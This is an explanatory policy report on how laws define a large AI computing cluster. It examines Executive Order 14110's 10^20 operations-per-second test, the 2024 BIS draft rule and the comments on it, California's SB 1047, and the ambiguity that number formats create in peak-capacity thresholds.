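# Defining a computing cluster for AI regulation: the Executive Order 14110 threshold and its alternatives

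## What a computing cluster is and why a law has to define it

A computing cluster is a set of computers networked so that they can work on one task together. Scientists have long used clusters to forecast the weather and simulate physics, and the largest ones now train and run AI models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a very large cluster. The order had to specify which clusters counted, so it defined them as machines in a single data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any later law that singles out the largest AI sites will also need a definition.

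Computing clusters are harder to count than cars because they have no natural boundary. AI hardware comes in nested layers, and engineers can connect almost any layer to its neighbors with enough cable.

### From one chip to several campuses

The basic unit of a computing cluster is the AI chip, a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Several chips share a machine, also called a node or a server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a fairly modest training cluster, describes 63 machines with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, or 504 chips in total, with three machines held back as spares. Machines stand in racks, tall cabinets with shared power and cooling. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), one rack at the company's newest sites, called Fairwater, holds up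 to 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. Racks fill a hall, halls fill a building, and several buildings may share a campus.

A cluster of more than 100,000 chips "inevitably" spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), so Meta connects nearby buildings into one network. But messages take longer between racks than within one. A message between racks in the same zone (Meta's word for a section of a building) takes 7 times as long as a message within one rack. A message between zones takes 15 times as long, and one between buildings takes 30 times as long. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) attributes the extra time mainly to the switches along the way and the longer cables.

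Microsoft has gone further and linked its Fairwater site in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin over a dedicated fiber network, because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any one facility. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in one year. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* (Shilov, November 2026) also lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the firms working on networks that join data centers across regions.

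Engineers sort this wiring into tiers. The scale-up network connects chips within one machine or rack, using very fast links that Nvidia says let them behave "as a single engine of compute". The slower scale-out network connects machines or racks across the data center. Nvidia calls links between data centers scale-across. In the 504-chip cluster, each chip can send about 7,200 Gbit/s over the scale-up network and 400 Gbit/s, one-eighteenth as much, over the scale-out network.

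The boundary between the tiers is also moving. Nvidia's scale-up group grew from 8 chips to 72 in one chip generation, and the company plans groups of up to 1,152. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which also extends the fast links well beyond one server. A rack of 72 chips on such links now does the job that an eight-chip server did a few years ago, which makes even "machine", seemingly the clearest word in the order's definition, somewhat ambiguous.

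### Why a legal definition mentions network speed

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. Developers train many copies of the model at once. Each copy works through its own share of the training text and computes a gradient, which is a proposed correction to every parameter. The chips then add up the gradients from all the copies and apply the same total correction to every copy, so the copies start the next round identical. On Meta's cluster of roughly 100,000 chips, a normal round takes about 20 seconds, so the chips exchange gradients over 4,000 times in a full day of training.

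A single copy of a large model is also too big for one chip. Meta spreads each copy over thousands of chips, which have to pass intermediate results to each other within every round. Si and colleagues explain that exchanges that directly hold up the calculation stay on the fastest links. The gradient exchange between copies carries a lot of data, but the chips can do much of it while they calculate, so distance slows training less. Meta therefore keeps each copy inside one zone or building and lets the gradients cross between buildings.

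All of this happens in lockstep, so one slow machine can stall the entire job, as *From Detection to Recovery* notes. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a description of another training system, calls communication between chips the fundamental limit on scaling up. The effect of a slower network depends on the number of chips. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) models the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on two networks, one half as fast as the other. The two performed alike up to 2,048 chips, but at 4,096 chips the best arrangement on the slower network ran 1.64 times slower. The figures are simulated, and both networks are much faster than the order's 100 Gbit/s, but the results show why builders of large clusters spend so much on networking.

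Two warehouses with 50,000 identical chips each can do the same amount of arithmetic. But if one owner has wired the chips together for training and the other rents them out singly, over ordinary connections, to thousands of small customers, only the first warehouse can train a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capabilities). A network test can tell the two apart, but it depends on how people train models today. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call fast interconnection essential for frontier training under current techniques, and warn that better methods for training over slow links would make the extent of a cluster harder to establish.

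### Operations, and operations per second

The order's size test uses a unit that is easy to confuse with its neighbor. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually handle fractions and very large or small values. FLOPs add up to a quantity of work. FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed. The two differ as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, running for a week:

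312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

The order set its threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. One A100 would need almost four days to do what a cluster at that threshold could do in one second.

The 312 trillion figure is a theoretical peak, the speed the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Real workloads run slower because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization. At an illustrative utilization of 40 percent, the A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

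Breakdowns reduce a cluster's output further. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that when 100,000 chips run in lockstep, something fails every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Their new method lets the healthy copies keep working while the broken one restarts, which raised that share to 80 percent. The cluster could then do nearly twice the work with the same theoretical peak. This makes it hard to base a threshold on actual output, which depends on software that the owner keeps improving. The order used the peak, which is practical because an official can calculate it from a data sheet and a chip count, but it always overstates actual output.

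A chip's data sheet lists several peak speeds because speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Microsoft cites a 4-bit format as one reason its Fairwater chips reach higher totals. If a law sets a threshold in operations per second without specifying the format, it is unclear which peak speed applies.

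### Rules on a training run and rules on a cluster

Executive Order 14110 used both units. Besides the cluster test, it required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Both of these thresholds count the total operations in a training run, regardless of how long it took or what hardware it used. A cluster threshold instead measures capacity, whether or not anyone uses it. Heim and Koessler describe the order's cluster test as a threshold on "the mere possession of computing infrastructure". A cluster exactly at the order's threshold would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical peak, and longer in practice.

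Whether a law regulates training runs or clusters determines who has to comply, because the developer of a run and the owner of the cluster are often different companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site and Anthropic as its user. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, and OpenAI uses it.

The definition also decides which activity falls under the law. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a site may not serve a single training run, because operators can run many jobs at once or divide the site among customers. Epoch AI also finds that average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of what a site could draw, so some capacity stands idle. A cluster rule therefore applies to sites that may never host a large training run. It can also miss a very large run if the developer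 spreads the work over several sites that are each below the threshold, whereas a rule on the run itself would still apply.

One argument for the cluster rule is that big sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, permits and company announcements. When it does not know which chips are inside, it can estimate the power available to the computing equipment from the cooling equipment visible outside. It believes about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders can see far less of a training run, so a regulator depends on information from the developer or whoever rents out the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check the identity of customers who exceed a set total of operations and report the high-risk ones to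 the government. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into total operations.

### What the definition is for

A government might use a definition of a large cluster in a reporting rule, in a licensing scheme, or to decide which sites the state should own. Reporting is the least demanding of the three. Under the order, the owner had to tell the Commerce Department that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, and could then keep operating it. Under a licensing scheme, the owner needs permission to build or operate the cluster, and the government can refuse. O'Gara and colleagues discuss technical ways to enforce this, such as chips that stop working unless a regulator renews a cryptographic license, and an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect to one another. They come close to discussing state ownership only in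 a passing remark that states might eventually become more involved in developing AI systems directly.

Any of these could in principle cover every server room in the country, but there are good reasons to limit them to the largest sites. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on training runs as a first filter, which lets regulators look closely at a few developers and spares smaller ones the burden. The same reasoning applies to reports on clusters, and more strongly to licensing, where a refusal can end a project. O'Gara and colleagues note that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 H100s, and find it more feasible and desirable to govern these than the many startups and academic researchers who use the same hardware. Cost alone would limit state ownership to a few sites, since the largest cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to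 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

When Epoch AI launched that database, the 13 large US sites in it held the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips, roughly 15 percent of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A law confined to those sites would not have covered the other 85 percent. That is defensible if the danger comes from the few projects that need an enormous cluster, but much less so if it comes from AI computing in general. What counts as "largest" also changes quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

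Whoever drafts the definition must decide which machines count as one cluster and how to measure its size. Microsoft describes each Fairwater site as one coherent cluster, but its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* also describes "a network of sites" supporting one job. Depending on the definition, the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are one cluster or two, and Meta's linked buildings are one cluster or several. Size can be measured in operations per second, chips, or megawatts, and the choice can change which site ranks first. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site, by electrical power, although Epoch's projections for mid-2026 had put Colossus 2 ahead in computing power.

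## The definition in Executive Order 14110 and its 2024 redraft

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register on November 1, 2023, defined which machines count as one cluster. It combined a lasting duty to report with a temporary technical test, which was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. Commerce drafted a replacement in September 2024 but never finished it, so the temporary test is the only one that ever applied.

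### Who had to report, and what

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from model developers and cluster owners. Companies working on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, had to describe their training plans, their protection of the finished model and the results of their safety tests. The cluster clause applied more broadly, to any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster", so a university would have had to report too. It required less information, but reports had to include each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

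Parts of this wording are unclear. "Possess" is clear enough when a company runs its own models on its own site, but at a site like New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, both companies could plausibly be in possession. The order does not define "potential", which could mean a cluster still under construction or one whose owner has not yet worked out whether it passes the test. Model developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", but the cluster clause omits those words, so a single report might be enough. Trade associations later complained about much the same uncertainty in Commerce's draft.

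Commerce's power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Commerce assigned the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls and has long surveyed defense suppliers. BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. According to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024), BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The survey may therefore have missed some cluster owners covered by the order, since a company could own an enormous cluster without training large models of its own. BIS called the survey a pilot in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*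 (2024).

### The interim test

Section 4.2(b) told Commerce to define which clusters were large enough, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, a cluster counted if it had a set of machines that met all of the following conditions:

- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
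- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Machines are transitively connected if a chain of links joins them, each meeting the stated speed, even when no cable runs directly from one to the other.
- Their theoretical peak for AI training was 10^20 operations per second, counting operations on whole numbers (integers) as well as floating-point ones. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at 16 bits.

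Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting" and "watermarking", but not "computing cluster", "machine", "datacenter" or "transitively connected". One trivial problem is that the test, read literally, covers only clusters of exactly 10^20 operations per second, though the drafters surely meant at least that many. A more important one is that the order describes a cluster that "has" a qualifying set of machines, so the cluster could be bigger than the set. An owner with one fast group of machines and several slower groups attached to it could not tell from the text whether to report the computing power of the fast group or of all the groups.

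The drafters defined a floating-point operation rather strangely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In programming, an assignment stores a value, so copying a number from one place to another would count as an operation. Chip makers don't count copying in their peak speeds, and it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted owners to add it. The definition also doesn't specify a number format, although the format can change a chip's peak speed severalfold.

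Section 4.2(c) also used this test. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce decided which models those were, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that passed the test. Domestic developers, by contrast, had to report any model above 10^26 operations, whatever hardware they used.

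This meant a foreign customer could have rented a cluster with half the threshold speed and trained a model of the relevant size without anyone having to report it. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

### What BIS changed

BIS published its draft on September 11, 2024 and took comments for a month. The draft altered almost every part of the cluster rule.

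| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, individuals, other organizations or entities | US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including foreign branches), individuals in the US |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |
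| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| A multiplication plus an addition | No rule | Two operations |
| Schedule | None for clusters | Every quarter |

The biggest change is the deletion of the words about a single data center. Only the phrase "data center networking" still suggests a building. Linked sites could therefore count as one cluster if the connection between them were fast enough. BIS did not draw attention to this change. It said it had "included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", then asked for comments on "proposed updated collection parameters" that differed from those conditions.

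The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the draft's cluster threshold as higher than the order's because the required network speed had tripled. The network condition is stricter, and it would have excluded some clusters that the order covered, because the new speed falls between two common link speeds, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. But the draft also removed the location condition, which could have covered others, so the net effect depends on how owners connect their sites.

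Two of the changes specify how to count operations. One excludes sparsity, a chip feature that skips zeros in a fixed pattern and doubles the advertised peak speed. With the doubled figure, a cluster would reach 10^20 with half as many chips, so the exclusion keeps some smaller clusters below the threshold. The other change, the rule on multiplication and addition, prevents undercounting. Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C), which a chip can do in one step. Counting that step as one operation would halve the cluster's official speed. BIS counted it as two, which it described as the industry convention. BIS still did not name a number format.

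### How the reports would have worked

Under the draft, a company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any relevant activity planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have to cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Mayer Brown notes that failure to report could lead to up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford such a cluster.

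The draft listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address: training activities, possession of the model's parameters, safety tests, and other risks from the models or to national security. None of them mentions a cluster's location or computing power, which the order specifically called for. BIS could still have asked about these, since the list was not exhaustive. But despite having "computing clusters" in its title, the rule had little to do with them after the owner's first email.

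BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range covers both the model and cluster thresholds, so it does not show how many owners BIS expected the cluster threshold to cover. A lower bound of zero is also odd, given that BIS had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. BIS expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

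### The missing reasons for 10^20, 100 and 300

Neither the order nor the BIS proposal gives a reason for any of the three numbers. BIS argued that to make sure the defense industry has access to advanced models, the government needs to know how many companies "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. This reason for collecting information on clusters supports some threshold tied to training, but not 10^20 in particular, because a cluster with one-tenth of that speed can train the same models in ten times the time.

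Chaudhry (2024) raised this problem for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. Chaudhry pointed out that a cluster at the threshold could train a model using 10^26 operations in 11 days. It could perform 10^23 operations, the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, in 1,000 seconds. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate, because that is roughly the speed needed to perform 10^26 operations in one quarter.

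The suggestion assumes that chips run at their theoretical peak. Performing 10^26 operations in 91 days takes about 1.3 × 10^19 per second, which rounds to 10^19. At 40 percent utilization, however, the cluster would need a theoretical peak of about 3.2 × 10^19, roughly midway between 10^19 and 10^20 on a logarithmic scale. Chaudhry's argument is a good reason to set the threshold well below 10^20, but not necessarily ten times lower.

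### What other commenters wanted

The most common question about clusters was whether an owner had to keep reporting one that BIS already knew about. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) found the draft unclear on this and proposed that owners only confirm that the cluster was still running. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked for guidance on clusters "in continuous use". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the same point in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). All three also wanted fewer reports and thought that BIS had underestimated the paperwork. The Chamber asked for one report a year.

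They had found a real flaw in the draft. In its explanation, BIS said a company would report every quarter for as long as it met the requirements, with "a simple notification" when nothing had changed. But the proposed legal text covers only acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, not operating one the company already has. Read literally, the text would require an owner with no new plans to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report, and the owner could then stop. After less than two years, BIS would no longer have an up-to-date list of the largest clusters, even if all of them were still running.

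The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit, proposed filling the gap in BIS's questions with a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Owners would list the types and numbers of their chips, the connections between them, the total power use and any planned expansion. They would also estimate how much of the cluster's work was training and describe how to shut it down. Officials could use this inventory to recalculate a cluster's size whenever they changed the definition, whereas a single figure for total computing power would leave them reliant on the owner's method of calculation. MIRI also wanted details of customers who stayed below the reporting threshold, since some might be doing so on purpose.

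Chaudhry proposed a similar measure, a national registry of large groups of advanced chips. It would track individual chips, and sellers would report what they sold and to whom. One worry was that the biggest companies would resell their old chips as they upgraded, and new clusters could then form undetected. The registry used the order's definition of a cluster, including the single data center and the 100 Gbit/s network speed. None of the five comments, from Chaudhry, MIRI, CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber, discussed BIS's new wording, including the changes to location and network speed that most altered what counted as a cluster.

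CCIA and SIIA did ask for a consistent way to measure computing power. They recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but those principles cover how to count the operations in a training run, not which peak speed an owner should use for a cluster.

Others argued about computing thresholds in general. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called them a poor guide to risk and recommended thresholds based on how well a model performs. This is reasonable for models, which developers can test, but it can't be used to decide whether a cluster is large. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) accepted computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold", which is close to how the order treated it.

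### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his AI policy. BIS had not finalized its rule by then. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an online index of the rule's documents, still listed only the 2024 proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal.

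The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on clusters, but did not by itself remove the power to collect them. BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 executive order that delegates the president's powers under that act.

### California's version

California almost put a similar definition into state law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", are transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The wording is almost identical to the order's, but the bill, like the BIS draft two weeks later, did not require the machines to be in a single data center.

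The bill attached more duties to the definition than the order had. A cluster's operator had to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", rather than report the cluster to the government. A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly. Because these duties applied only to operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, the bill had the same gap as the order's rule on foreign customers. The operator of a cluster half that size didn't have to check anyone, even a customer who spent two months training a covered model on it.

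Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was to the model threshold, not the definition of a cluster. A year later he signed a narrower AI safety law, SB 53, which left out SB 1047's customer checks.

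## Peak computing capacity and what 10^20 operations per second means

The 2023 order, the BIS draft and California's SB 1047 differed on buildings or network speeds, but all three put the threshold at 10^20 operations per second. That figure is less precise than it looks, because a chip has several theoretical peaks and none of the three texts specifies which one to use. For the H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, an owner could defend placing the threshold anywhere from about 25,000 to 101,000 chips. For Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, the range is 2,000 to 25,000, and a very literal reader could stretch it to 400,000.

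### Converting 10^20 into chips

Chip makers quote peak speeds in petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second is therefore 100,000 petaFLOP/s, and dividing it by one chip's peak speed gives the number of chips needed to reach it. An H100 peaks at 0.989 petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs about 101,100 H100s. The table shows the same calculation for Nvidia's later chips and for shorter number formats.

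| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Fastest format, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 ÷ 0.989 = 101,100 | 100,000 ÷ 1.979 = 50,500 | Not listed | 100,000 ÷ 3.958 = 25,300 |
| Blackwell | 100,000 ÷ 2.5 = 40,000 | 100,000 ÷ 5 = 20,000 | 100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000 | 100,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 100,000 ÷ 2.5 = 40,000 | 100,000 ÷ 5 = 20,000 | 100,000 ÷ 15 = 6,700 | 100,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000 |
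| Rubin | 100,000 ÷ 4 = 25,000 | 100,000 ÷ 17.5 = 5,700 | 100,000 ÷ 35 = 2,900 | 100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 |

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1.979 petaFLOP/s, twice the figure in the table, with an asterisk beside the format. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s, tells its cluster's users that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the ordinary values are half as large. Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, also assumes sparsity, so one chip reaches 2.5 petaFLOP/s without it. Versions of the H100 also differ in speed. The H100 NVL is slower than the standard H100, and a cluster would need about 120,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second.

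Measured at 16 bits, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold fell by three-quarters from the H100 to Rubin. Measured in the fastest format each chip offers without sparsity, the number fell by 94 percent, from 50,500 to 2,900. Faster chips account for about a fourfold reduction, and the shift to shorter formats accounts for slightly more than another fourfold. At 72 chips per rack, 2,900 Rubin chips fill about 40 racks.

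The number format matters just as much for a large site. According to Nvidia's specification, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips reaches 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, 60% above the order's threshold. At 4 bits, the same site reaches 14 × 10^20, or 20 × 10^20 with sparsity.

### Which operations count

The trade publication Data Center Dynamics noticed in the week Biden signed the order that it didn't specify a number format. The publication listed 64, 32, 16 and 8 bits as possibilities and guessed that the White House meant 16, because AI companies usually report performance that way. The guess was reasonable, but nothing in the order confirms it. At 64 bits, the format scientists use for precise simulations, an H100 peaks at only 67 trillion FLOP/s, so a cluster would need about 1.5 million of them to reach the threshold.

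The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" further widens the choice of number format. Developers train AI models mostly with floating-point numbers, but Heim and Koessler note that this could change, so they count operations of any type. The drafters may have had the same idea, since a rule limited to floating-point arithmetic would give developers a reason to switch to integers. If so, a cluster should qualify when it reaches 10^20 with either type, and the owner should calculate its capacity using the fastest format available.

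But the text doesn't tell owners to use the fastest format, and integer speeds have fallen sharply on recent chips. Blackwell does 8-bit integer arithmetic as fast as 8-bit floating-point, but Nvidia lists Blackwell Ultra's integer speed as one-thirtieth of its floating-point speed. According to Wccftech, a hardware news site, a Rubin chip performs 0.25 × 10^15 integer operations per second, so reaching 10^20 would take 400,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips would be at a quarter of the threshold if its owner counted integer operations, and at 35 times the threshold if the owner counted 4-bit floating-point operations. A regulator would surely reject the integer count, but the law should be clear enough to prevent the dispute.

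The order's closing words, "for training AI", narrow the possible counts a little. They make the integer and 64-bit counts hard to defend, since developers train large models mostly in shorter floating-point formats. They probably also exclude speeds that rely on sparsity, since Nvidia's Rubin specification lists the sparse 4-bit speed under inference (running a finished model) and the lower speed without sparsity under training.

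The order's wording still doesn't specify a single number format. Nvidia advertises the H100's 8-bit arithmetic as a way to speed up training, so thresholds of 101,100 and 50,500 H100s are both defensible. The number of chips also changes as developers learn to train with fewer bits. Nvidia promoted Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit format for inference, but it rates Rubin's for training too. An owner who followed this marketing would put the threshold at 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips but only 2,900 Rubin chips, a sevenfold drop in one product generation without any amendment to the rule.

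"For training AI" could also describe what the owner uses the cluster for, rather than how to measure its speed. A company that uses its cluster only to answer chatbot queries might then claim to have no capacity for training, even if the machines could start a training run tomorrow. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering machines that "can be used" for training.

BIS's draft added "without sparsity", which excludes the speeds in the last column of the table. But officials can't always find the right speed by halving the advertised one. Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak is 20 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 15 without. An official who halved the 20 would get 10 and wrongly conclude that the owner needed 10,000 chips to reach the threshold instead of 6,700.

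The draft refers to "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", which is if anything broader than the order's wording. An owner of Rubin chips could still put the threshold at 25,000, 5,700 or 2,900 chips, depending on the type of operation counted.

A few words, such as "at 16 bits, without sparsity", would have settled this for now. US export controls on AI chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers. Choosing one format is simpler, but chip makers don't improve every format equally. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits. If developers move their training to 8 bits, a 16-bit rule will miss more than half of the 8-bit gain.

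### How long a training run would take

The cluster threshold and the order's threshold for models are linked by a simple formula:

time = total operations ÷ (theoretical peak × utilization)

A cluster with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second would reach the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full utilization, or about 29 days at 40 percent. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so such a cluster could use more computation in a month-long training run than almost any model then in use had required. Perhaps the drafters chose 10^20 with a run of that length in mind.

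The formula only works if the peak is measured in the number format used for training. Suppose an owner has 2,857 Rubin chips, just enough to reach 10^20 at 4 bits, but trains at 16 bits. The peak at 16 bits is 1.14 × 10^19, so at 40 percent utilization a run of 10^26 operations takes about 253 days, instead of 29 at 4 bits. The cluster meets the threshold in either case, but in a year it could complete twelve such runs at 4 bits and only one at 16 bits.

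The link between the two thresholds also weakens with time. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If training a leading model takes 10^26 operations now, two years of that growth would raise the figure to 1.6 × 10^27. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold would need 463 days to finish that run, too long for a company trying to keep up with its rivals. This is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only sites that can train frontier models, though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

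### The case for and against theoretical peak

An official can calculate a cluster's theoretical peak from a parts list, before the owner has run anything on it or even finished building it. This helps with a rule like BIS's draft, which covers plans for the next six months. Once the law names a number format, any two officials with the same list should get the same answer.

A measured speed has none of these advantages. Officials would need to choose a test program, and the owner would have to stop paid work to run it. Companies usually tune their machines to do well on speed tests, but an owner hoping to avoid regulation would want a low score and could easily get one by making the computer run slowly.

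In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international system for halting dangerous training runs. They favor basing its trigger on peak capacity because everyone must be able to apply it in the same way. They accept that memory and network speed limit what a cluster can do in practice, but they consider these too complex and variable for the trigger and suggest leaving them to secondary checks.

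Peak capacity does not account for limits such as memory speed. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, so it must perform about 590 operations for each number it reads to reach its 16-bit peak. Rubin's memory is nearly six times as fast, but its 4-bit peak is 35 times the H100's 16-bit peak, and reaching it takes about 910 operations per number. Training reuses each number many times, so it can come reasonably close to the peak. Other work, such as generating text for a few users at a time, often leaves the arithmetic units idle. Network delays and breakdowns, like those on Meta's cluster, reduce actual performance further.

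These gaps would matter less if peak capacity ranked chips correctly, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent technical analysis, estimates that racks of Rubin chips will run most existing workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as racks of Blackwell Ultra. That is close to the ratio of their 16-bit peaks, 1.6, and well below the ratio of their 8-bit peaks, 3.5. Nvidia, however, projects that a developer could train a very large model with a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. The 16-bit ratio for that pair is also 1.6, but the 8-bit and 4-bit ratios are 3.5, which is closer to Nvidia's projection. Both figures are forecasts rather than measurements, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in its own. The gap between them may also narrow as developers rewrite their software to use fewer bits.

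For a reporting rule, a twofold error in the size of a cluster is tolerable, because the owner loses only some time on paperwork and the government can ask follow-up questions. The larger problem is that a single chip's peak speed differs eightfold or ninefold between number formats. This problem comes from careless wording rather than from the use of a theoretical peak.

### An earlier attempt: export controls and MTOPS

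The US government regulated computers by their theoretical peak performance long before the order. In the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell fast computers to countries such as China, Russia, India and Israel, because the buyers might use them to design weapons. Officials rated each computer by its composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that MTOPS indicated a machine's raw speed but not how well it would run a particular program.

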